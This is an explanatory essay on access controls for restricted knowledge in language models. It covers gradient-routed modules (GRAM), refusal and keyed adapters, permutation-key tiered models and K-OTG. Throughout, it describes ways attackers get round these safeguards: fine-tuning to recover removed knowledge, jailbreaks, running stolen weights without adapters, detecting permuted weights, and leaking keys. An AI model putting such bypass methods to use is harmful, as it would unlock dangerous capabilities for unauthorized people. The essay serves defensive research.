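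The provider could therefore reasonably filter advanced virology out of the training data for both its public model and the power company's version, since neither needs it. A thief who wanted a model with that knowledge would first have to find or write the training material. Security knowledge has to stay in both models because ordinary programmers and the testers rely on it. If someone stole the public version, only its refusals would keep the thief from using its security knowledge, and none of the 21 models in TamperBench kept its refusals against every attack.

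## Removable modules for restricted knowledge

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data produces a model that can't do the restricted work for anyone, including the people the provider trusts. A removable module would let one model serve both authorized and unauthorized users. The developer trains the model so that restricted knowledge collects in a separate set of weights, then attaches those weights only for authorized users.

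A model without the module should have little specialist knowledge for a jailbreak to bring out, unlike a model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it. If the provider put advanced virology in a module, it could attach the module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it out of the public version and the power company's copy. Someone who stole the power company's copy would not get the virology module, but someone who stole all the provider's files would get every module.

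### Gradient routing

Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how a change in each weight would affect the model's error. Normally, every training example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking some gradients depending on the example, so that the developer decides which part of the network learns from which data. After training, the developer can delete the part that learned from restricted material.

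In a test on a model with 700 million weights, the researchers took 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", and confined what the model learned from them to 80 neurons (small computing units) in each of its first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error on virology text and, even more, on ordinary web text. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two virology texts, as an attacker might. Its error on virology remained 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for web text.

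The virology gap was nearly as large when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 chosen tokens out of the measurement, so the model had lost more than those words. They call this absorption. Once one part of the network is useful for a subject, it also helps with related text that nobody directed to it, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method and used it to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. An attacker had to fine-tune this model on 92 million tokens of biology text before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million tokens, and a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million. The refined method slowed the learning of general knowledge by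 about 6%.

### How GRAM works

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) handles several restricted subjects in one model. Researchers at AE Studio developed it with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. Roland and colleagues describe the steps below, and the settings given are from their main experiment.

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each restricted subject. Each group is a tenth as wide as the layer's general-purpose neurons. All the groups for one subject form its module.
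2. The developer labels each training text as general or as belonging to one restricted subject.
3. When the model reads a virology text, it uses its general weights and the virology module together to predict each next token. The module always learns from the result, but the general weights learn only about half the time.
4. When the model reads a general text, its general weights always learn. About a fifth of the time, the training also switches on a random module, so that the model's general performance doesn't depend on which modules are present.
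5. When someone uses the model, the operator keeps the modules that person may use and deletes the others.

With four subjects, each expanded layer computes

output = general neurons + m₁ × module 1 + m₂ × module 2 + m₃ × module 3 + m₄ × module 4,

where each m is 1 if the operator has attached that module and 0 otherwise. Values in between also work. As the researchers raised one module's m from 0 to 1, its subject returned gradually while general performance stayed the same, so a provider could in principle grant partial access.

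Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the third step by describing the general weights as frozen while the model trains on restricted text. Updating these weights some of the time improves the model but also lets restricted knowledge into the part that everyone uses.

### The compute ratio

To measure how much a model has lost, Roland and colleagues compare it with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the data:

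compute ratio = training steps the baseline needed to reach the model's error ÷ training steps in the baseline's full run.

Suppose the baseline trained for 20,000 steps, and a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology text only as well as the baseline did after 10,000 steps. The GRAM model's compute ratio for virology is then 10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.5. The researchers prefer this measure to the error because error falls more and more slowly as training goes on, so a small difference late in training can represent a lot of computation.

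Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for subjects the model should keep and 0 for those it should lose. Zero is unrealistic because much of a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which the model learns elsewhere. A filtered model is therefore a fairer standard for removal.

The ratio also shows the drawback of the compromise in the third step. In small models whose general weights were never trained on restricted text, the ratio was 0.88 for kept subjects and 0.69 for removed ones. When the general weights were always trained on it, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89.

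### Children's stories and dual-use subjects

The first experiment used models with 26 million weights and 2 million computer-written children's stories. Four of the 48 story topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules. The researchers compared GRAM with three alternatives. The first was data filtering, with a separate model for each combination of topics. The second used LoRA adapters, each trained on one topic and attached to a model trained only on the general stories. The third was MaxEnt, the unlearning method that had merely suppressed knowledge in the larger models described earlier. It trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about restricted text.

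| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

With a single training run, GRAM came very close to matching filtering. The LoRA version removed more but was also worse at general stories. Fine-tuning on 128 short samples per topic almost completely undid MaxEnt. When given an opening about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM wrote about a small alien if the alien module was attached and about tiny robots if it was not.

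The second experiment used models with 800 million weights and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a fairly rare programming language that stood in for specialized software. Training used 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each restricted subject. GRAM and the LoRA adapters both performed about as well as filtering did on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Filtering took five times as much computing because it needed five separate models.

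To test whether the knowledge was really gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 500,000 tokens from each removed subject, for up to 200 passes. GRAM and LoRA resisted this attack about as well as filtering did. But the attack was small, using only 1.3% of the full model's training text on each subject. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model. The attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used nearly 600 times as many tokens.

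The cybersecurity module is also weaker evidence than its name suggests. It was trained on research papers about security, networking and operating systems, while the general training data still included 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code. Removing the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but the experiment doesn't show that deleting the module would stop a larger model from writing exploits.

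### Larger models

In the third experiment, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA produced results close to those of filtering at every size. With all three methods, larger models fell further behind their baselines on the removed subjects and regained less through fine-tuning.

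Some of that improvement comes from the test's design. The attacker always had about 500,000 tokens per subject, which was roughly a fifth of the subject's training data for the smallest baseline model but only 0.2% for the largest. The compute ratio is also relative to a baseline that improves with size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. A provider worried about theft of a frontier model would care about that absolute ability, which a falling compute ratio doesn't show to be low.

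The results for the largest models are also less certain because the researchers trained each 2-billion-weight and 5-billion-weight version only once. At 5 billion, GRAM performed unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it kept. The researchers attribute this to a change in their training procedure, and their chart includes a guess at the correct value.

### Combined modules and missing labels

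GRAM and LoRA performed similarly in the main tests but differed in two others. When the researchers attached all four GRAM modules at once, the model did as well at virology as it did with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all four together. Adding the four LoRA adapters together made the model worse at every subject. Four modules that combine freely give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of one model. The provider could give the power company the cybersecurity module, a vaccine laboratory the virology module, and a government laboratory both.

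The second test addressed missing labels, a weakness of filtering. The researchers trained models with 400 million weights and hid the labels on half the training data. Filtering and LoRA handled the unlabeled half as general text, so their general weights learned restricted material from it. GRAM let every part of the model learn from the unlabeled half. With all the modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering and LoRA. Its general performance was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

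Roland and colleagues think absorption explains this. The labeled virology texts make the virology module good at virology, and it then absorbs most of the knowledge in the unlabeled ones. Because the researchers hid labels without regard to content, the unlabeled texts resembled the labeled ones. A real classifier, however, would probably miss unusual documents, which may be harder for a module to absorb. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error as a question for future research.

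### What GRAM still lacks

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. According to Roland and colleagues, production use would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

A larger gap is that the researchers tested only models that had just finished their original training. Commercial chatbots also go through instruction tuning, which teaches them to answer requests, and nobody knows whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. There is reason to expect it would weaken it, because if the provider tuned all of the model's weights on exploit requests and their answers, the general weights could learn what the security module was supposed to contain. The provider might avoid this by applying the same routing during instruction tuning, but no one has tested that.

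All the scores also measure how well a model predicts the next token. A model that is worse at predicting virology papers is probably worse at helping with virology, but the experiments don't show how much worse.

### Locket's refusal adapters

LoRA adapters offer a simpler way to build removable modules, since they attach to a finished model. Roland and colleagues tested a version in which the base model was trained without the restricted material and the adapter adds it. The adapters may have done well partly because they had little to learn. The researchers caution that LoRA might not perform as well as GRAM if each subject involved a long period of further training.

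Locket, which He and colleagues published in October 2025, uses adapters in the opposite way. The base model has every feature, and each adapter makes it refuse requests for one of them, such as mathematics. When a customer logs in, the server checks which features the account includes and attaches a refusal adapter for each of the others. Locket is meant to let a company sell individual features of a chatbot without running a separate model for each combination.

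To make the refusals hard to evade, the researchers trained each adapter against deliberate interference. They searched for small changes to the model's activations that would make it answer a locked question, then trained it to refuse in spite of them. This created a problem when they combined adapters, because the refusals reinforced one another until the model answered everything with "Sorry, sorry". Their solution limits the strength of the combined adapter in each layer:

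maximum strength = τ × the strength of the strongest single adapter,

where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that they choose by testing. If the combination exceeds the limit, the server scales it down.

They tested Locket on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and up to four features: mathematics, database queries, summarizing conversations and MMLU's exam questions. The models refused every ordinary request for a locked feature. Performance on unlocked features fell by at most 7 percentage points, mainly because MMLU includes mathematics questions. In Llama 3, for example, locking MMLU lowered the mathematics score from 28% to 22%. Jailbreaks succeeded at most 5% of the time, far less often than the strongest ones had against the password locks. Attaching an adapter took about a second per login and didn't slow the model's answers.

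Locket users have no prompt password to share, but anyone using a shared login would still get its features. Locket also gives no protection once someone has the weights, because the base model is fully capable and a thief could leave the adapters off. A server error that failed to attach an adapter would also remove that adapter's restriction. With GRAM, or with adapters that add knowledge, the same kind of error would leave the user with less than they were entitled to.

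### LOCKET's keyed adapters

An unrelated system, LOCKET, has the same name in capitals. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, designed it to protect personal information, such as the names in a company's emails, and did not test it on dangerous skills. An organization using LOCKET trains two adapters for the same base model, a "revealing" one on the original documents and a "defended" one on copies with the personal details masked.

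An authorized request begins with a secret key, which the system treats as a single token outside the model's public vocabulary. A small additional network reads the model's internal state at that position and selects an adapter. The system then removes the key and generates the answer. If the key is missing or wrong, the system uses the defended adapter.

This arrangement prevents the rest of the prompt from changing the selection. Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the state at the first position can't depend on anything that comes later. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested this with 3,922 prompts, including jailbreaks, damaged keys and genuine keys in the wrong place, and the system chose the right adapter every time. They also tried each of the 128,259 tokens in one model's vocabulary as the first token, and only the key unlocked the revealing adapter.

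They then measured leakage in five models with 1 to 8 billion weights, using court cases, restaurant and business reviews, and emails from the energy company Enron. In one attack, the adversary used the model to choose which of 50 candidate names was missing from a document. On court cases, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model identified the right name 52.6% of the time with the key and 7.5% without it, compared with 2% for random guessing. In another test, on a smaller Llama model, they increased the number of generated texts from 500 to 15,000. The number of personal details recovered rose from 3 to 46 with the key but never exceeded 3 without it.

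The system always selected the correct adapter, so selection errors can't explain the leakage that remains without the key. Some of it may come from context, because the defended adapter still learns the unmasked parts of each document. In a test of whether an attacker could tell which documents a model had trained on, masking reduced the attacker's score from 0.69 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Adding random noise during training, a technique called differential privacy, reduced it to 0.50.

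Anyone with a stolen key can use the revealing adapter until the organization replaces the key. Replacing it requires updating only the small selection network, unlike changing SudoLM's key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy exclude misuse by authorized people and have not studied attackers who adapt over many turns.

For the provider, ordinary server code would be simpler than a secret token. The server already knows which account has logged in, so it can choose the adapter directly, as Locket does. The four designs differ more in what an outsider would find without the attachment:

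| Design | What the base model contains | What the server attaches | Without the attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | General knowledge and some restricted knowledge that leaked in | A knowledge module for each permitted subject | Restricted knowledge is mostly missing |
| LoRA on a filtered model | General knowledge | A knowledge adapter for each permitted subject | Restricted knowledge is mostly missing |
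| Locket | Everything | A refusal adapter for each forbidden feature | Everything is available |
| LOCKET | General knowledge | A revealing or a defended adapter | The organization's private data is missing |

A provider that expects theft would therefore do better with an attachment that adds knowledge, and would have to store it separately from the base model. Other designs instead keep both versions of the model in a single file and switch between them with a secret key.

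### Skills that may not separate

All designs that remove knowledge face the objection that some dangerous skills consist largely of ordinary ones. For example, Cloud and colleagues note that making biological weapons requires much of the same knowledge as biology in general. If the developer removes only texts about weapons, the model might still learn enough from the rest of biology, but removing everything relevant makes the model useless to biologists.

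They suggest that gradient routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can. They acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and claim only that routing could reduce the harm. The experiment by Shilov and colleagues gives this some support. For any given level of performance in neighboring fields such as medicine and chemistry, their method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, though it still reduced performance in those fields.

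GRAM also seems to remove specialist facts more than general ability. In sample sentences, deleting a module raised the model's error mainly on technical words such as "fission" and "viral" and barely affected the words around them. The researchers chose these sentences as illustrations, so they may not be typical. Like filtering, GRAM may therefore work better for virology than for hacking. If the provider moved its texts on exploits into a module, the public version might know fewer attack techniques but still be able to find the flaws they rely on. Roland and colleagues accept that skills that overlap heavily with ordinary ones may be impossible to separate cleanly by any method.

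A capable model might also work out what the developer removed. A commenter on Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can keep learning and derive missing knowledge themselves. Someone replied that it would, and that the same question applies to filtering. If a user feeds a model large amounts of virology material, the developer can watch for it and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. Deriving the knowledge also takes more computation than already having it.

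The reply is convincing when a user has to supply the missing knowledge through the provider's service. It is weaker if the model can work out the answer from general biology and chemistry, because the prompt might then contain nothing suspicious. The provider could still check the model's reasoning and answers, but it would be relying on classifiers again. Nobody would monitor a thief running a stolen copy, and the extra computing would deter fewer people as models became better at reasoning. The experiments on GRAM don't test whether a model can work out the missing knowledge. They measure text prediction in models with at most 5 billion weights.

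## Secret keys that rearrange the model's weights

A provider that uses removable modules has to withhold some of its files. Another design would let it publish one complete set of weights for everyone. Anyone can run these weights as an ordinary model. Authorized users use a secret permutation key to reorder some of the weights, which gives the model abilities that the ordinary one lacks.

Suppose a model has two weights, a = 2 and b = 5, and computes a × x + b. For an input of 10, it gives 2 × 10 + 5 = 25. Swapping the weights changes the output to 5 × 10 + 2 = 52, even though the model still contains the same two numbers.

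With such a key, the power company could download the public model, run it offline in its own building, and unlock exploit writing for its twelve testers.

With a permutation key, anyone can read every weight and run the public model, and only the second arrangement of the weights is secret. Encryption, by contrast, makes a file useless to anyone without the key. In Wang, Du and colleagues' *SECNEURON* (2025), for instance, the developer encrypts a model once, and each customer can decrypt only the neurons needed for its permitted tasks. A permutation key also differs from a password, which is only text in the prompt. Another prompt may bring out the behavior that a password locks, but no prompt can reorder the weights.

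The idea began as a way to hide a model. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) imagined an industrial spy smuggling a company's secret model out inside a harmless one. They trained one network on four image-recognition tasks, each with its own arrangement of the same weights. On every task, the network was within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of one trained for that task alone.

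### How Tiered Language Models work

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, June 2026) introduced Tiered Language Models, which use permutation keys to control access. The keyed configuration moves about 5% of the weights, called the tier parameters (S), while the public configuration leaves them all in place. Each swap exchanges a neuron or an attention head (a component that relates tokens to one another) with one in a different layer.

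Adding a key to a finished model would damage it, because the key rearranges the model's weights. When the researchers randomly swapped 5% of the weights in Qwen-3-8B, its MMLU score fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore train both configurations from the start, in two stages.

The first stage is joint pretraining on public text. Both configurations learn to predict the next token, but their errors affect different weights:

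gradient for S = ∇ℓ_key

gradient for all other weights = ½ ∇ℓ_pub + ½ ∇ℓ_key

Here ℓ_pub and ℓ_key are the errors of the public and keyed configurations on the same text, and ∇ is the gradient. Errors in the public configuration never change S, so training pushes that configuration to rely on the other 95% of the weights. Later changes to S should then have little effect on the public configuration.

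The second stage is private fine-tuning. The developer freezes the other weights and trains only S, using the restricted data and the keyed configuration. The public configuration still contains the weights in S, so the developer adds a penalty for any drift in its behavior:

L(S) = L_priv(S) + β × R(S)

R(S) = average over public texts of KL(p_before ‖ p_now)

L_priv is the keyed configuration's average error on the restricted data. p_before and p_now are the public configuration's next-token probabilities before this stage and now. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers used 0.1.

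The key protects only what the model learns in the second stage. Both configurations learn from the public text, so the provider would have to keep restricted material out of it, with all the difficulties of data filtering.

### What the two configurations learned

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights. These models are too small to have dangerous skills, so they used harmless stand-ins for those skills.

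| Private ability | Model size | Keyed configuration | Public configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, from 4 billion tokens | 650 million | Steady improvement in Spanish, stable English | No improvement in Spanish, stable English |
| Following instructions | 650 million | Win rate rose from about 50% to above 85% | Win rate fell to about 15% |
| Facts from 400 invented biographies | 180 million | Recalled all of them | Recalled none |

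The two configurations were clearly separated, but their win rates add up to about 100%, which suggests that the AI judge compared them with each other. If so, 85% shows only that the keyed model usually beat one with no training in following instructions. The keyed models were still weak. Given the Spanish for "The capital of Spain is", one continued with "one of the cities of the province of Madrid".

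The researchers also built a model with three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish. Each key unlocks a level that includes the ones below it, so a user with the Spanish key also gets German and Turkish. This suits security clearances better than separate specialties. If the provider put hacking on one level and virology on the next, the vaccine laboratory would get hacking along with virology.

### Training cost and key size

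Running both configurations at every training step roughly doubles the computation. Running the keyed one at every twentieth step adds only about 5% and works nearly as well. The public configuration also needs about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality. Together, these add about 11% to the computation, far less than training a second model would. However, the provider must choose the key before pretraining begins.

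The key is small because it lists only which units to swap. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the most compact encoding would take 5.85 kibibytes (KiB) for the smaller model and 539 KiB for a model with 200 billion weights. A LoRA adapter for the larger model would take 3.7 gibibytes, about 7,000 times as much. On one H100 GPU, applying a key took under 4 milliseconds for models with up to a billion weights and 41 milliseconds for one with 30 billion.

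An adapter still has one security advantage. If the provider withholds it, the public file doesn't contain the adapter's knowledge in any form. A tiered model's public file contains everything, so its protection depends entirely on nobody working out the arrangement. Outside researchers can't study a withheld adapter, which El Feghali and colleagues say conflicts with open science, but without the key they couldn't study the keyed configuration either.

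*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing about 5% of a model's most influential neurons from the file and using their weights as the key. Without the key, image classifiers did no better than guessing. An attacker who had the locked file and a fifth of the training data raised accuracy to at most 28.3% on pictures of clothing, compared with 92.6% for authorized users. The tests covered only models that sort images or text into categories, not models that write.

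### Attempts to unlock the model without the key

Anyone can get the weights of a published model, so El Feghali and colleagues tested against adversaries who had a full copy of them. They used only the invented biographies in these tests, because a fact recalled from them is clear evidence of leakage.

In the first test, the adversary had half the biographies and fine-tuned the public configuration on them. The fine-tuned model learned that half perfectly but reproduced nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. A model that had never seen any biographies did just as well.

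The researchers contrast this with password-locked models, whose hidden abilities often returned after a little fine-tuning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help a model infer another's, whereas the experiments on password-locked models restored general skills such as mathematics, for which one example helps with the next. A better test would measure whether a few instruction-following examples restore that skill faster in a tiered model than in an ordinary one. The public configuration also learned its half of the biographies about as fast as the ordinary model, so the design does not slow an adversary who already has the restricted material.

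The second test gave the adversary part of the key. Accuracy stayed near zero until the adversary had more than 90% of it, then rose steeply. A partial leak would therefore reveal little through ordinary use of the model.

In the third test, the adversary tried to identify the weights that the key moves. Fine-tuning had left many of them unusually small. A simple detector that used only the size of the weights found about 54% of the moved units, although the researchers had given it the number to look for. It did not identify which units to swap with each other, which is most of the secret. In the model with three keys, the best detector's score fell to about 41%.

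The number of possible keys is enormous. With N units and k swaps, it is

N! / ((N − 2k)! × 2ᵏ × k!),

where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. Four units and one swap allow 6 keys, while the smaller model's key involves hundreds of swaps. But a large number of keys doesn't make a lock secure. A puzzle that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and newspaper readers solve such puzzles over breakfast because they don't have to try them all.

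El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they have no cryptographic proof of security. They did not test their method against adversaries who search systematically for the arrangement or analyze the model's activations, and they warn that a better detector could narrow the search. They also don't know whether larger models would leak in new ways. These gaps matter more for a published file than for a model on a server, because if someone found an attack years later, the provider could not fix the copies people already had.

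Some related theory is encouraging but doesn't fill the gap. Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network has an arrangement that performs a given secret task is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Particular cases can still be easy, and the proof doesn't cover Tiered Language Models. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, note that an informed attacker can detect and reverse known rearrangements that leave a model's answers unchanged. A tiered model's key changes the answers, so this attack doesn't seem to apply.

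According to *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), a proof of security must show that an adversary with the weights and a limited number of authorized answers can neither build an equally good model that needs no permission nor forge permission for a new request. The paper proves that such a system is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong way of hiding how a program works, can be applied to the model. It also proves that no system is perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorized answers.

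### K-OTG

*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) scrambles the model's internal states rather than rearranging its weights. Khan first fine-tuned the model on pairs of examples, which taught it to answer normally if the prompt began with a key for general use, coding or mathematics, and to reply with a block marker if there was no key.

A program then intervenes just before the output layer, which turns the model's final internal states into a score for each possible next token:

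scores = H̃Wᵀ + b,

where H̃ = HT⁻¹ with the right key, and H̃ = HT_pub without one.

H is the final internal states, and H̃ is the version that reaches the output layer. W and b are that layer's weights, and the raised T means that W's rows and columns are swapped. T is a secret transformation that reorders the numbers in H, changes some of their signs and reflects them. The server creates a new T for each request, and T⁻¹ reverses it. T_pub is the scrambling used for requests without a key. The equation shows only the reversal, so the system must also apply T beforehand for authorized users to get normal answers.

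Khan tested a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. The models gave suitable answers to 91–96% of prompts with the right key and at most 10% with a wrong one. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was about a million without a key, compared with about 30 for authorized users. The system generated text about 40% more slowly than the original models. The authorized Llama model solved 67% of the mathematics problems, compared with 94% for the original, but the tests used no more than 20 examples per task, so they give little evidence of how much quality was lost.

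The high perplexity is also weak evidence of security. In normal service, the server returns the block marker without running the model, so an ordinary account check would stop the same people. Khan assumes that nobody can bypass the scrambling program or steal the server's secret. An adversary with the weights could run them without that program, and Cheng and colleagues make the same objection to any check that is separate from the model's own calculations. K-OTG is therefore an extra control for the provider's servers and would not protect published weights.

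Secret scrambling can also fail while a model is running. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on a different system, which scrambles the model's stored internal states. On two small models, the attack recovered every token in users' text, though not always in the right order.

### After someone shares the key

Suppose one of the power company's testers emails the permutation key to a friend. The friend downloads the public file, applies the key and saves the reordered weights as a new file, which works without the key. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that one person who unlocks a model can distribute it to everyone else.

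Customers have leaked weights before. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked one of Mistral's older models, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden identifying mark. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the model appeared on the forum 4chan and that early tests rated it at least as good as Mistral's strongest open model. The watermark may have helped Mistral find the source of the leak, but it couldn't help the company recall the copies.

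A permutation key would be easier to leak than a model, since it is small enough to email. McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, the download page for one of the research models, includes the "secret" key alongside the weights. This is harmless for a research release, but it shows that an outsider would need only the key and the weights to unlock the model.

The provider could not withdraw permission by changing the key. A new key would presumably require new pretraining, and the old key would still open every copy of the old file. The scheme in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* allows a new key with each update, but this protects only later versions. The paper lists ways of revoking a leaked key as future work. SECNEURON can change a customer's permissions by exchanging small keys, but a customer who had saved the decrypted neurons could presumably keep using them.

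Tracing a leak is more realistic. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes putting a different set of hidden marks in each customer's copy, so that the owner can identify a leaker even if several customers work together to hide the source. But this wouldn't work if all authorized customers used one public file and one key, because a leaked key would look the same whoever had shared it.

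The provider could release the key only to verified hardware, so that the testers never saw it, and refuse to release it again once their permission ended. Each machine's security would then matter much more, because breaking into one server would expose the shared permutation key and unlock the file that everyone has already downloaded. If every customer had its own encrypted file and key, the same break-in would expose only one customer's copy.

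Cheng and colleagues propose replacing the shared key with a separate permission for each request:

p = σ(h(x), k),

where x is the request, h(x) is a short code computed from it, k is a key that never leaves the owner, and σ is the procedure that produces the permission, p. A leaked permission would work for only one request, and the provider could end access by issuing no more of them. But the check has to be so deeply built into the model that removing it would ruin the model, and Cheng and colleagues expect this to take years of research. Their working system instead relies on hidden marks and financial penalties to catch unauthorized use afterward. Even the full version would need to contact the provider for every request, so it would not work on the power company's offline systems.
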